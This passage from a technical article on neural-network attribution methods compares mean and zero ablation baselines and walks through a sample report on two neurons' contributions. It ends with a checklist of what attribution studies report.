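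Circuit scores need similar care. To test ways of choosing attention heads in a Llama model, *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) zeroed all the heads that weren't chosen. For several languages, removing the heads that preserved the most accuracy did comparatively little damage. The paper suggests that other heads could do the same work, or that zeroing the rest had removed interference. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), swapping in activations from other inputs made good scores much easier to get than mean ablation did, but the resulting circuits were less satisfying, so easier scores are not evidence of a better baseline.

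### A report on the two neurons

Suppose an analyst wants to know why the output of 7 is higher than usual. That question calls for the mean baseline, and an honest report might read:

We measured how much two neurons contribute to an output of 7 on one input. Our baseline is each neuron's average activation over 2,000 news sentences, which is 3 for the first and 0.2 for the second. We chose this baseline before seeing the results, to explain why the output is above average. With both neurons at their averages, the output is 3.6. The second neuron accounts for 2.4 of the difference and the first for 1. The ranking depends on the baseline. With a baseline of zero, the first neuron scores 4 and the second scores 3. The first neuron never fell below 2 in our sample, so a zero baseline measures what its whole signal adds, not what would happen on a different sentence. The second neuron is never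 exactly 0.2, but changing only its baseline to 0, its most common value, raises its score to 3 and still ranks it above the first. Replacing each of 100 other neurons with its average did not change the output. We make no claim about which neuron matters more in general.

The zero-ablation result belongs in the report even though it answers a different question, because many readers will assume that a neuron's "contribution" means its contribution compared with zero.

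### What to report

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. One of their sample reports covers Integrated Gradients on an image classifier in a few lines, down to the width of the blur (30 pixels) and the number of steps (200). They wrote the checklist for input features and left research on internal mechanisms out of its scope. This shorter list combines some of their items and adds what internal features require:

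- **Output:** the model, the input or set of inputs, and the exact quantity explained, such as a probability, a raw score or a loss.
- **Features:** what counts as one feature, its layer and position in the text, and any grouping, rescaling or removal of signs.
- **Baseline:** the value or distribution, the data behind it, the number of samples, and the question it answers.
- **Absence:** how the value function fills in absent features, whether later parts of the network recompute, and what happens to a sparse autoencoder's error.
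- **Calculation:** the sharing rule, the number of steps or sampled coalitions, the random seeds and the estimated error.
- **Totals:** the output at the baseline, and the gap between the sum of the scores and the difference they should explain.
- **Checks:** results under other baselines, random controls and known-answer cases, including any that failed, and the replacement value used in each deletion or insertion test.
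- **Known weaknesses:** correlated features, unnatural combinations of activations, and anything else likely to affect the result in this setting.
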